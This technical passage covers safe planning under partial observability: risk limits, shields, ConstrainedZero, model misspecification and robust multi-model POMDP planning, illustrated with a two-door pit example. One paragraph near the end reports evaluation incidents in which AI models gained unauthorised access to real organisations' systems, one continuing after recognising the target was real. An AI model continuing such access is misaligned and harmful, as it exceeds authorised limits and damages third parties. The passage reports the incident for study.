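CGCP's high rates show how often plans that are good by the ordinary standard rely on some branches to make up for others. They are not failures of the algorithm, which was not designed to avoid overspending in this sense. In the larger tunnel problem, CGCP sent the rover into tunnel A in 51% of the runs in which the rover had observed rocks there. Avoiding overspending hardly lowers the reward in the medium rock-sampling problem but lowers it by more than a third in the large one.

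Some of that loss may come from the algorithm rather than the constraint. ARCS must distinguish histories that lead to the same belief with different allowances, so it searches a larger space. When Ho and colleagues set the limit too high to have any effect, ARCS reached a reward of 15.3 on the medium rock-sampling problem after 1,000 seconds, while an ordinary POMDP planner reached 24.0. ARCS is also incomplete, so it may run forever even when a valid plan exists, but if it finishes, its plan meets the constraints.

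A recursive constraint limits the expected cost given what the agent knows at the time, so a rover can still hit rocks that it had good reason to think were not there. A limit on the worst case would rule out such collisions, but in many hidden-state problems no useful plan could meet it. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022) take a similar approach for problems with continuous states, and let the user set the confidence with which a condition on the agent's beliefs must hold.

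### The two-door example with a limit of 1% or 2%

In the two-door example, a 1% limit rules out opening a door at a lead of two reports, where the risk is 3.0%, but allows it at a lead of three, where the risk is 0.55%.

With a limit of 2%, the two-report rule is still too risky, and the three-report rule uses barely a quarter of the allowance. The agent could toss a weighted coin at the start and follow the two-report rule with probability q and the three-report rule otherwise. The total risk is

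q × 3.02% + (1 − q) × 0.55%,

which equals 2% when q is about 0.59. The table gives the expected scores with the pit at 0, since the limit now takes the place of the penalty.

| Rule | Total risk | Average number of reports | Expected score | Highest risk at the moment of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of two | 3.0% | 2.7 | 5.9 | 3.0% |
| Coin toss between two and three | 2.0% | 3.3 | 5.2 | 3.0% |
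| Lead of two for the left door, three for the right | 1.8% | 3.4 | 5.1 | 3.0% |
| Lead of three | 0.55% | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.55% |

The two-report rule has the higher score, so a planner that maximises the score increases q until the risk reaches the limit. The same method would reach the 1% limit if the agent followed the two-report rule in 18% of runs.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the limit is supposed to protect. An operator with 1,000 such agents would lose about 20, as agreed in advance, and might be satisfied. But an agent that follows the two-report rule opens the door at a known risk of 3.0%, although one or a few more reports would usually reduce it to 0.55%. The coin toss gave the agent no information about the pit. If people are exposed to each decision, they have good reason to object that a 2% limit allowed a 3.0% risk.

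Researchers disagree about randomised plans. Khonji and colleagues argue that users rarely trust chance in safety-critical decisions. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the best plan without randomness can be arbitrarily worse than the best randomised one. In this example, the plan in the third row of the table avoids the coin toss and still has nearly the same score, because it requires less evidence before opening the left door than before opening the right.

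That plan also shows that randomness is not the main problem, because it still opens the left door at a risk of 3.0%. Its average risk stays below 2% only because the agent is more careful with the right door. A recursive constraint of 2% rules out both this plan and the coin toss, since opening at a lead of two would exceed the limit. The agent is left with the three-report rule, which lowers the score from 5.2 to 4.2. For a fatal outcome, the recursive constraint seems closer to what a user means by a limit of 2%.

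### ConstrainedZero: learning to estimate the risk

Calculating risk exactly is impractical when the states are continuous or the plan is long. ConstrainedZero instead estimates risk with a neural network, which it combines with a tree search while the agent acts. It extends BetaZero, an earlier planner that penalizes danger in the reward.

The network takes the mean and spread of the belief as input and outputs a recommended action, an estimate of future reward and an estimate of the probability of failure. Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the agent acts in many simulated runs, and the program labels each step 1 if the run fails at that step or later, and 0 otherwise. In the second, the network learns to predict these labels, the rewards and the actions chosen by the search.

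During the search, the planner combines the immediate probability of failure p with the network's estimate p′ for the next belief:

F = p + δ(1 − p)p′.

With δ = 1, this has the same form as the execution-risk recursion. It is exact if p′ is the risk for an agent that has survived the current step. Moss and colleagues instead derive it by assuming that immediate and later failures are independent. In the hazard example, both depend on whether the hazard is there, so treating them as independent gives 41% instead of 33.6%. A value of δ below 1 lowers the estimate by making later failures count for less.

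The search should choose only actions with F at or below the target Δ₀. But early in training, or in a difficult situation, no action may meet that condition. The planner therefore keeps an adjustable threshold Δ(b) for each belief, which starts at Δ₀. After each estimate, it changes the threshold as follows:

- if F is above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀);
- otherwise, it falls by ηΔ₀.

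η sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 1%, one rise is as large as 99 falls. The planner also keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest F among the actions it has tried, so at least one action is always available. When it selects an action, it uses Δ(b) or Δ₀, whichever is larger.

Moss and colleagues tested the method on three problems. In LightDark, an agent must work out its position and stop at the origin, and it fails if it stops anywhere else. In the collision-avoidance problem, an aircraft must pass another with more than 50 metres of vertical separation. The third problem is to inject carbon dioxide into underground rock without a leak. The risk limit is 1% for the first two problems and 5% for the third. Each entry gives the failure rate over 100 runs, followed by the average reward.

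| Method | LightDark | Collision avoidance | Carbon storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1%, 13.1 | 0%, −0.74 | 5%, 2.6 |
| Fixed threshold | 66%, 27.5 | 3%, −1.00 | 69%, 6.2 |
| Search without the network | 1%, 1.9 | 32%, 0.00 | 100%, 6.9 |
| Network's recommended action, no search | 1%, 12.9 | 0%, −0.86 | 6%, 2.5 |

The fixed threshold probably has high failure rates, even though it never relaxes the limit, because the program multiplies the score of every forbidden action by zero. If all actions exceed the limit, a slightly risky action scores the same as a disastrous one. The adjustable threshold keeps the safest action available. The last row suggests that most of the benefit comes from the trained network, and the search adds a small improvement.

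On LightDark, Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with BetaZero at penalties between 10 and 1,000. ConstrainedZero outperformed BetaZero's best trade-offs between reward and failure, and the user didn't have to search for a suitable penalty.

These results support using the method to aim for a chosen level of risk, but 100 runs are too few to confirm that the risk is at most 1%. An agent with a true risk of 3% per run would have about a 19% chance of failing at most once in 100 runs.

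The theory behind the threshold does not close that gap. Moss and colleagues cite a proof that the threshold converges to the target, but they acknowledge that approximations during planning may still cause deviations. The update rule's rises and falls cancel out when about 1% of the network's estimates during the search are above the threshold, whether or not those estimates are correct. If the network gives a fatal action a failure probability of 0.5%, the planner allows it. The planner may also use a threshold above Δ₀, though never one below it, so when the agent finds nothing safer, it can take an action whose estimated failure probability exceeds the target.

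### Plans with no fixed length

RAO* and the approximation method of Khonji and colleagues both assume a fixed number of steps. The two-door task has no natural limit on steps, since the agent may listen any number of times. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that, for plans of unlimited length, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold. If every run ends at the goal or in a fatal state, that question is equivalent to whether some plan keeps the risk of a fatal state below a given limit.

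It is hard to prove that no such plan exists. If a plan reaches the goal with a probability above 99%, it does so within some finite number of steps, so a planner that considers plans of one step, then two, then three, will eventually find it. In the two-door example, the best chance of success is 85% with one report, 93.9% with three, 97.3% with five, 98.8% with seven and 99.4% with nine, so the search succeeds once it allows for nine reports and the opening of a door. If the best possible chance were 98.9%, longer plans could keep getting closer to that figure, and the search might never establish that 99% is out of reach.

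Algorithms can still provide reliable bounds. *Fast planning under uncertainty with explicit operational and safety guarantees* (Rossi, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) describes HSVI-RP, a method that computes a lower and an upper bound on the highest achievable probability of reaching a set of target states. Both bounds are correct whenever the search stops, but only the lower one is guaranteed to converge to the true value, as one would expect from the undecidability result.

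Rossi and colleagues propose using such bounds in a shield with a probability threshold. The shield allows an action if the lower bound on its probability of success is above the threshold, and blocks it if the upper bound is below the threshold. If the threshold lies between the bounds, the planner needs more computation or a cautious default. For example, if the user requires 99% and the bounds for an action are 98% and 99.5%, the planner cannot yet determine whether the action is acceptable.

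Another approach is to look for types of problem that an algorithm can always solve. *Revelations* (Belly and colleagues, 2025) studies POMDPs in which the agent is certain to learn its exact state eventually. For two classes of such problems, an algorithm can analyse the finite belief-support MDP to decide whether some policy meets a specification with probability one. The specification can include tasks that never end, which are undecidable for POMDPs in general. The result covers only probability one, so it does not help a user who would accept a 1% risk. The two-door example is also outside these classes, because the agent can never be certain where the pit is, however many reports it gets from an 85% accurate sensor.

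## What a safety guarantee must know about the domain

A shielded agent's zero risk and the three-report rule's 0.55% risk are both calculated from a model, so they hold in the real domain only if the model is right about what each calculation depends on. A model can have the wrong probabilities, the wrong set of possible transitions or the wrong list of fatal states, or it can lack states or actions that exist in the real domain.

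| Error in the model | Shield that only avoids fatal states | Shield that also promises the goal | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong probabilities | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Extra transition that never happens | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| Missing transition | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Fatal state not on the list | Can fail | Holds if the state is a dead end in the model | Can fail |
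| Missing state | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Missing action | Holds if the agent never takes it | Holds if the agent never takes it | Holds if the agent never takes it |

### Wrong probabilities

A shield uses only information about which events are possible, so it still works if an event modeled at 1% probability happens 30% of the time. In their work on local shields, Carr and colleagues give this as a reason to use a shield. Designers often know what could go wrong, but precise probabilities require a lot of data or expert knowledge.

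A risk limit depends on the probabilities directly. Suppose the agent in the two-door example opens a door at a lead of three reports, and each report is correct with probability q. The true risk is

(1 − q)³ / (q³ + (1 − q)³).

| True accuracy of the sensor | True risk | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.14% | 3.7 |
| 85% | 0.55% | 4.2 |
| 80% | 1.5% | 4.8 |
| 70% | 7.3% | 6.4 |
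| 60% | 22.9% | 8.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 9.0 |

A planner that assumes 85% accuracy calculates a risk of 0.55% in every row, and the agent always has the same belief when it opens the door, because each update uses the assumed accuracy. The rule meets a 1% limit only if the sensor is at least 82.2% accurate, so overestimating the accuracy by three percentage points breaks the limit. With a 60% accurate sensor, the agent would need a lead of 12 reports to meet the limit, which takes about 59 reports on average.

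The calculated risk can be wrong even if the sensor's accuracy is estimated correctly. If the sensor is correct in 85% of runs but repeats the same report throughout each run, the agent soon reaches its lead of three, but its risk is still 15%. A test that takes one report from each run would measure the accuracy correctly but would not detect the repetition.

Designers usually have to estimate error rates from a limited number of tests. Scarbro and Mangal warn that a single best estimate can be badly misleading, especially for combinations of state and observation that are rare in the data, so they use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to find a range that contains the true rate with a chosen confidence. If the two-door sensor gives 85 correct reports in 100 tests, the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 91%, and the risk of the three-report rule could be from 0.08% to 2.8%. With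 850 correct reports in 1,000 tests, the lower end of the interval is about 83%, where the risk is 0.9%, just within a 1% limit.

The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability, the intervals computed from the test data contain all the true error rates, and if they do, every action the shield allows meets the required level of safety. This holds even if the agent visits some states more often than they appear in the test data, because the intervals describe the errors in each state separately. It may not hold if the error rates themselves change after deployment. An interval from tests in clear weather may not contain the error rate in fog, and more tests in clear weather would only make the interval narrower.

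### Which transitions are possible

A partial model states which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr and colleagues prove what a shield computed from such a model guarantees in the real POMDP. Let T be the real transition function and T′ the one in the model. They consider two ways in which the model can match reality:

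- **Graph-preserving:** T′(s, a, s′) > 0 exactly when T(s, a, s′) > 0. The model contains all the real transitions and no others.
- **Over-approximating:** T′(s, a, s′) > 0 whenever T(s, a, s′) > 0. The model contains all the real transitions and may contain others.

For a shield that only avoids fatal states, an over-approximating model is enough. The proof follows the true state through the run:

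1. At the start, the model's belief support contains the true state.
2. Whatever transition the agent really makes is also in the model, so the next support contains the true next state. The observation cannot remove that state, because the state has just produced it.
3. The shield keeps the support inside the winning region, where no support contains a fatal state. The true state is therefore never fatal.

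Extra transitions in the model can add states to the support and make the shield more cautious, but they never remove the true state. The argument depends on the paper's formal definition, which requires every real transition to appear in the model. The paper's sentence introducing this theorem reverses the condition, requiring every transition in the model to exist in reality.

A shield that also guarantees reaching the goal needs a graph-preserving model. Suppose the two-door room has a lever, and the model includes a transition where pulling it opens a third, safe door. With the 85% sensor, the shield blocks the other two doors and leaves the agent to pull the lever until the third opens. If the lever is broken, the agent stays safe but pulls it forever, so the guarantee of reaching the goal is false. Checking an exact model would have revealed that no winning policy exists.

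Carr and colleagues state that if the model is any less accurate than this, it is generally impossible to build a shield with the same hard guarantees. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) similarly requires the model for another kind of shield to cover every valid transition of the environment, or there is no safety guarantee.

### One missing transition

Suppose the two-door sensor is perfect and, in the model, waiting never moves the pit. In reality, if the pit is on the left, each wait has a 1% chance of moving it to the right. The table shows what happens after the agent hears "left" and then waits.

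| | Model without the transition | Model with the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Support after the report | {left} | {left} |
| Support after waiting | {left} | {left, right} |
| Doors the shield then allows | Right | None until another report |

An agent with the incomplete model may wait ten times and then open the right door. Its risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, although the shield is supposed to guarantee zero. With the complete model, the agent has to listen again before it opens a door, and the risk is zero. The designer needs to know that the pit can move, but not that the probability is 1%. If the pit never moves, the agent has only listened one more time than it needed to.

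A model in which every action might be fatal over-approximates any domain, but its winning region is empty. To get a useful shield, the designer has to rule out some events, and each exclusion is a claim about the real domain that could be wrong.

If the events that the model excludes are rare, the risk they add is limited. Until one of them happens, the run is also possible in the model, so the shield keeps the agent safe. The total risk is therefore at most the probability that an excluded event happens during the run. This bound weakens as the run gets longer, and calculating it requires probabilities that the shield was meant to work without.

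The theorems also assume that observations are correct. If the model omits the errors of a sensor that is wrong once in 10,000 reports, the agent's risk is 0.01% instead of zero.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

An agent can detect some model errors during a run. If its support is {left} but the pit has moved to the right, it hears "right" when it listens again. No state in the model fits both the support and the report, so the support becomes empty, which proves that the model is wrong. With the 85% sensor, either report is possible wherever the pit is, so no sequence of reports can empty the support. The agent would have to notice that the reports disagree more often than the model predicts.

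*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that checks its own assumptions. One example is a controller for a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

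The system checks each step against the assumptions. When it detects a violation, it pauses the agent, weakens the assumptions to fit what happened and computes a new shield. If no shield can meet all the requirements, it weakens the requirements too. It has to do this in the mine, because the pump cannot be both on and off.

This kind of repair requires the system to observe the violation, which is easy in the mine because the controller observes both the water level and the methane, but may be impossible when the state is hidden. The agent also has to survive the violation, because the repair comes only afterward.

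### Fatal states missing from the list

Suppose again that the agent has to lean over a crumbling edge to listen, and falls 1% of the times it does so. The sensor is perfect and the model includes the fall, but the designer forgot to mark the fallen state as fatal. A shield that avoids only the states marked fatal lets the agent listen any number of times. The opposite mistake, marking a harmless state as fatal, makes the shield stricter but not less safe.

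A shield that also guarantees that the agent reaches the goal would not let it listen even once. An agent that has fallen can never reach the goal, so a policy that might fall does not reach it with probability one. If the model's transitions and goals are correct, this shield doesn't need a separate list of fatal states.

A shield that only avoids fatal states still works if the model includes extra transitions, but it requires a complete list of fatal states. A shield that guarantees reaching the goal often doesn't need that list, but the model's transitions must be exact.

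However, some disasters do not stop the agent from finishing its task. A delivery robot that injures a pedestrian may still be able to deliver its parcel, so neither shield would prevent the collision unless the designer marks it as fatal.

### States missing from the model

Now suppose that both doors hide pits and each report is equally likely to be "left" or "right". The agent's model has only two states, each with one pit. The agent listens until one side leads by three reports, which takes nine reports on average, and then opens a door. It calculates a 0.55% risk of death, but it is certain to die.

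Bayes' rule cannot correct this error, because the missing state starts with probability zero and multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero. The update divides all the probability among the states in the model, so evidence against one pit position counts as evidence for the other.

Requiring more evidence doesn't help either, because the agent's model is wrong and the extra evidence only makes it more confident. With a required lead of ten, the agent listens 100 times on average and calculates a risk of about three in 100 million, but it still dies with probability one.

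The reports contain some evidence that the model is wrong. For example, a particular sequence of six "left" and three "right" reports has a probability of about 0.064% under the model. With two pits, "left" and "right" reports are equally likely, and the probability of the same sequence is about 0.195%, roughly three times as high. This is weak evidence, and the agent never makes the comparison because its model has no state with two pits.

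A shield with an incorrect model can fail even when the sensor is perfect. Suppose there is a pit behind each of two doors, but the model allows for only one pit. When the sensor correctly reports a pit on the left, the shield's support becomes {left}, so the shield allows the right door and the agent falls into the other pit.

The missing state doesn't have to be common to break a risk limit. If both doors hide pits in 1% of cases and the model is right in the rest, the three-report rule has a total risk of

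0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 0.55% = 1.5%.

No required lead can bring this down to 1%, because the two-pit cases alone account for that much. To do better, the planner has to represent the possibility that its model is wrong.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Whether a target was real was in effect a hidden state, and the instructions ruled out the dangerous possibility. Realistic details were poor evidence against the instructions, because simulated targets often have them too. According to Anthropic, the models were in most cases mistaken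 about whether the environment was real. But a correct belief was not always enough to prevent harm, since one model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another continued after recognising that it had reached a real system.

### Actions missing from the model

A missing action usually does less damage than a missing state. Suppose the agent could throw a stone through each door and hear whether the stone fell into a pit. If the model lacks this action, the planner finds no policy that can finish the task and is certain to avoid the pit, even though one exists. The agent then waits forever or takes an avoidable risk, but its calculations for the actions in its model are still correct.

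In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) study when an agent can find such actions. In their model, the agent knows that it may be unaware of some actions and can take a special "explore" action to try to discover one. Exploring leaves the state unchanged. In chess, for example, it corresponds to thinking.

The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that attempt t finds a new action, given that j actions remain undiscovered and the previous t − 1 attempts found nothing. If one action remains, the probability that the first t attempts all fail is

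(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, t)).

The result depends on how quickly D falls as the search goes on.

| Chance of discovery at attempt t | Still undiscovered after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |

In the last row, an example from the paper, the agent has a 50% chance of never finding the action, even if it searches forever. This can't happen with a shield's guarantee of reaching the goal, because an ordinary MDP's transition probabilities don't shrink over time.

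Halpern and colleagues prove that whether an agent can learn to earn a nearly optimal reward depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) and so on. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal reward, even if the agent knows every state, the number of actions and the highest possible reward. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm, URMAX, eventually learns to earn a nearly optimal reward. If the sum also grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, URMAX does so in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the required accuracy.

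The condition for success is often realistic. An agent that tests candidates at random from a known, finite set has the same chance of discovery each time, so the sum of these chances over unlimited tests is infinite. Halpern and colleagues give the example of learning to fly a helicopter by trying combinations of its controls.

A long, unsuccessful search doesn't always show that there are no actions left to discover. In another of their examples, undiscovered actions are harder to find when there are more of them. After t failed attempts, 9t actions could still be undiscovered, in which case the search would have failed 90% of the time. If the agent knows an upper limit on the number of actions, it can work out when to stop searching. Without that limit, it may settle for a small fraction of the available reward.

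These results cover reward but not safety. URMAX assumes that an unfamiliar action earns the highest possible reward until it has tried the action many times, but the agent doesn't survive the first try if the action is fatal. Exploring may also be dangerous in itself because, unlike a chess player thinking through moves, a robot testing new movements changes its state.

Halpern and colleagues also remark that being unaware of some states causes no major problems, because an agent that reaches a new state can use standard methods to decide what to do next. That is reasonable if the agent can see that the state is new and can still act there. When there is a pit behind each door, the agent finds out only by opening one, and then it can no longer act.

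## Planning against many possible models

A planner can allow for errors in its model by keeping several candidate models instead of one. In the two-door example, the candidates might differ in the sensor's accuracy (60% or 85%) or in the number of pits (one or two). Robust planning chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across the candidates. Bayes-adaptive planning gives each candidate a prior probability, treats which model is true as part of the hidden state, and updates the probabilities as reports arrive.

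### Guarding against the worst value in an interval

Suppose the designer knows only that the two-door sensor is between 60% and 90% accurate. A robust planner has to meet a 1% risk limit at every accuracy in that range. Opening a door at a given lead is riskier when the sensor is less accurate, so the agent needs a lead of twelve, the smallest that meets the limit at 60% accuracy. At that lead, the risk is at most 0.76%.

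A POMDP with intervals in place of exact probabilities is called an uncertain POMDP. The worst case is usually harder to find than in this example, because a large model has many intervals and the worst combination depends on the policy. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) treats the search for a policy as an optimisation problem. The unknowns are the policy's action probabilities and the probability of success from each state. Each state adds a condition that must hold for every distribution the intervals allow, so there are infinitely many conditions. But the worst distribution is always at a corner of the allowed set, so the planner only has to check the corners. The problem is still too hard to solve exactly, so the method solves a series of simpler approximations and, after each one, calculates the true worst-case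 performance of the resulting policy.

One of their tests is an aircraft collision-avoidance problem with 175,861 states. The table shows how long the solver took to find a policy that avoids a collision with the required probability.

| Required probability | Observations correct with probability 95% | 90% to 95% | 75% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 s | 40 s | 107 s |
| 93% | 137 s | 637 s | 1,314 s |
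| 95% | 274 s | 1,476 s | None found |
| 97% | 340 s | None found | None found |

With wider intervals, the search takes longer and fails at lower requirements. A suitable policy may still exist when the search fails, because the method finds only local optima and considers only memoryless policies. In the two-door example, a memoryless agent with a 60% accurate sensor would have a risk of at least 40%.

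*Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) adds memory. A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory states. Its action and next memory state depend on its current memory state and the latest observation. For a required lead of three, the controller needs five memory states, one for each lead from two reports in favour of one door to two in favour of the other. For a lead of twelve, it needs 23. The paper combines the memory states with the states of the POMDP, so that a memoryless policy for the larger model is a policy with memory for the original one. It also replaces the list of corners, which can grow exponentially, with a much smaller set of equivalent conditions.

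They tested this on a spacecraft that can switch between 36 orbits to avoid other objects. The probabilities of entering the intended orbit and of locating the objects correctly were between 50% and 95%. In the flight paths they show, a memoryless policy switched orbits 17 times, while a policy with five memory states switched four times. Policies computed from single estimates of the probabilities did much worse when the true values could be anywhere in their intervals, with the probability of a close encounter rising by up to 60 percentage points. This compares worst cases, which the robust policy is designed to improve, so it doesn't show how much the robust policy would gain or lose under typical conditions.

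The same paper includes a second collision-avoidance test, in which the other aircraft accelerates in a particular direction with an uncertain probability. A policy computed for probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 had a success probability of 0.55 when the range widened to between 0.2 and 0.8. The paper also lists success probabilities of 0.997, 0.976 and 0.76 for the widest, middle and narrowest ranges. These are probably in reverse order, since widening the range can't improve any policy's worst case.

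Both methods require each transition's probability interval to exclude zero, unless the transition is impossible in all the candidate models. They therefore protect against wrong probabilities, but not against a transition that the designer left out.

### A finite list of models

Sometimes the candidate models form a list rather than a range. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a treatment that has to work for two groups of patients when doctors can't tell which group a patient belongs to. In their model, the agent sees the state but doesn't know which of several MDPs, called environments, it is in, so one policy has to work in all of them.

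The two-door example has this form, with one environment for each position of the pit. Raskin and Sankur's algorithm for two environments first keeps the states from which an agent that knew the environment could win, then removes every action that might lead out of these states in either environment. With the 85% sensor, this rules out opening either door, which confirms that no policy wins with probability one.

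They also ask whether the agent can get as close to certainty as the user likes, which is possible in this case. The agent can repeat an action whose outcomes differ between the environments and count the results. If an outcome has probability d₁ in one environment and d₂ in the other, then

K = 2 ln(1/ε) / (d₂ − d₁)²

repetitions are enough to identify the environment with an error of at most ε. For the 85% sensor and an error of 1%, K is 19. The three-report rule needs only 4.2 reports on average, because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The calculation assumes that the agent can repeat the action without danger. It would not apply if each attempt to listen could kill the agent.

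An algorithm can answer both of these questions in polynomial time when there are two environments. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) extends the search for policies that win with probability one to any finite number of environments. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, which means an algorithm can solve it with polynomial memory but may need exponential time.

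This is still thought to be easier than the same problem for a general POMDP, because information about the environment is never lost. If the pit can move, a POMDP agent may rule out a state and later have to consider it possible again. An environment is fixed, so once an observation rules it out, it stays ruled out. The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Start with the set of all environments, and find the transitions that would rule out at least one of them.
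2. For each such transition, solve the smaller problem that contains only the remaining environments.
3. Use those answers to decide which states are winning while the full set is still possible.

Each smaller problem may lead to even smaller ones, but every step removes at least one environment, so a chain of problems is never longer than the original list of environments. The algorithm keeps only the current chain in memory and recomputes the rest as needed.

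The policy itself may still require exponential memory. Van der Vegt and colleagues describe a task with 2n environments in which the agent first makes n observations, each of which rules out one environment. It then has n guesses to find the true one among the n that remain. It must remember exactly which ones it has ruled out, which takes 2ⁿ memory states, or about a million for 40 environments. Their practical algorithm, which uses more memory to save time, was faster than a general POMDP method on almost all their test problems.

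| Problem | Candidate models | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with probability one | Two MDPs | Polynomial time |
| Reach the goal with probability one | Any finite list of MDPs | PSPACE-complete |
| Reach the goal with probability one | One POMDP | EXPTIME-complete |
| Exceed a chosen probability of success in every model | Two MDPs | NP-hard |
| Maximise the worst-case reward over a fixed number of steps | Finite list of POMDPs | PSPACE-complete |
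| Maximise the worst-case reward with no limit on steps | Finite list of POMDPs | Undecidable |

The fifth row is good news for robust planning. Planning for a single POMDP over a fixed number of steps is already PSPACE-complete, and *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) shows that the problem stays in that class when more candidate models are added. According to *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and Suilen, 2026), the complexity drops to NP-complete for some restricted types of model, such as those in which the agent receives no observations.

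### Improving the policy on its worst model

Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, look for good policies when both the state and the model are hidden. They call a list of candidate POMDPs a hidden-model POMDP. Since the general problem is undecidable, they don't try to find the best possible policy. Their algorithm starts with a finite-state controller and alternates between two steps:

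1. Find the candidate model on which the current policy does worst.
2. Adjust the policy slightly to improve its performance on that model.

The adjustment may make the policy worse on another model, so the algorithm keeps the best policy it has found so far. The first step calculates the worst-case value exactly, and it can handle long lists of candidate models because the models share most of their transitions.

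In a small example, an agent has to cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. Each policy designed for a single position hits the obstacle at least once on average in one of the other two models. The robust policy's probability of hitting it is at most about 2% in all three.

Galesloot and colleagues also tested policies computed for a uniform prior over the models. These policies maximise the average reward rather than the worst-case reward, so they follow the Bayesian approach with a fixed prior. Solving for the full list of models would have taken too long, so they gave the planner ten. The table shows the worst-case performance of the better of two such policies relative to the robust policy's. A value below 1 means the robust policy did better.

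| Problem | Number of models | Both policies computed and tested on ten models | Both tested on all models, with the robust policy computed for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 81 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Network | 140 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Rover | About 6,000 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Obstacles, 8 × 8 grid | About 12,000 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Power management | About 131,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

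The third column is the fairer comparison, because both methods had the same ten models. The robust method was clearly ahead on the last three problems, while the first three were close. An even prior did better on Network, even though the test measured worst-case performance, which robust planning aims to optimize. The robust algorithm can still get stuck at a poor policy. On Avoid, a robust policy computed from ten models outperformed one computed from all 1,600, with a relative score of 1.23.

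### Can the model change during the run?

Robust planning is often described as a game against an opponent called nature, which chooses the worst model for the agent. The solution depends on whether nature must choose one model at the start or can change it at every step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while wind makes it drift with a probability that changes over time.

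In the two-door example with a 60% to 90% accurate sensor, the required lead is twelve either way, because 60% accuracy on every report is the worst case. But suppose the designer may have connected the sensor backwards, so it is correct either 85% or 15% of the time. The agent can test it on a third door known to hide a pit.

If the wiring is fixed, the agent can keep testing until one kind of answer leads by four, and then listen at the real doors until one side leads by three. It misjudges the wiring with probability 0.10% and the pit with probability 0.55%, so the total risk is about 0.64%. If nature can switch the wiring before every report, the agent learns nothing about the next report from the tests. Nature can switch at random so that each report is correct half the time, and no policy that opens a door can then get the risk below 50%.

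Raskin and Sankur argue that letting the probabilities vary independently at each step is too pessimistic, because it ignores what the agent could learn about a fixed environment. Galesloot and colleagues fix the model at the start for the same reason. But if the wind does change, a policy that relies on what the agent learned earlier may fail.

In ordinary robust MDPs, it often makes no difference whether nature must fix the probabilities or can change them. If the uncertainty in each state and action is independent of the rest, an optimal agent needs no memory. The same probabilities are then worst for the agent each time it returns to a state, so nature gains nothing by changing them. Agents in POMDPs usually need memory, and nature can exploit what happened earlier in the run. Bovy and colleagues prove that the two versions can have different values. In their example, the agent can guarantee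 an expected reward of 66⅔ if nature must fix the probabilities, but only 65½ if nature can change them.

Whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing can matter even more. In another of their examples, the guaranteed value is 150 if nature chooses first and 30 if the agent chooses first. The lower value is appropriate for a real adversary who reacts to the agent, but it would be hard to justify for a worn sensor.

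### Treating the model as hidden state

In Bayes-adaptive planning, the hidden state consists of both the ordinary state and the true model. The agent starts with a prior over the models and applies the usual belief update to state-model pairs. Uncertainty about the model then becomes another kind of partial observability, and gathering information to reduce it is worthwhile if it leads to better actions later.

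If the designer thinks that a 60% accurate sensor and an 85% accurate one are equally likely, there are four possible pairs, one for each combination of pit and sensor. After n reports that all name the same door, the probability that the pit is behind the other door is

(0.4ⁿ + 0.15ⁿ) / (0.4ⁿ + 0.15ⁿ + 0.6ⁿ + 0.85ⁿ).

The risk is 1.94% after five agreeing reports and 0.96% after six, so a 1% limit requires six. Six agreeing reports also raise the probability that the sensor is the better one from 50% to 88%.

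If the agent knows how accurate its sensor is, it only has to remember the lead. Otherwise, contrary reports also matter because they suggest that the sensor is poor.

| Contrary reports | Reports needed for the favoured side | Required lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 |

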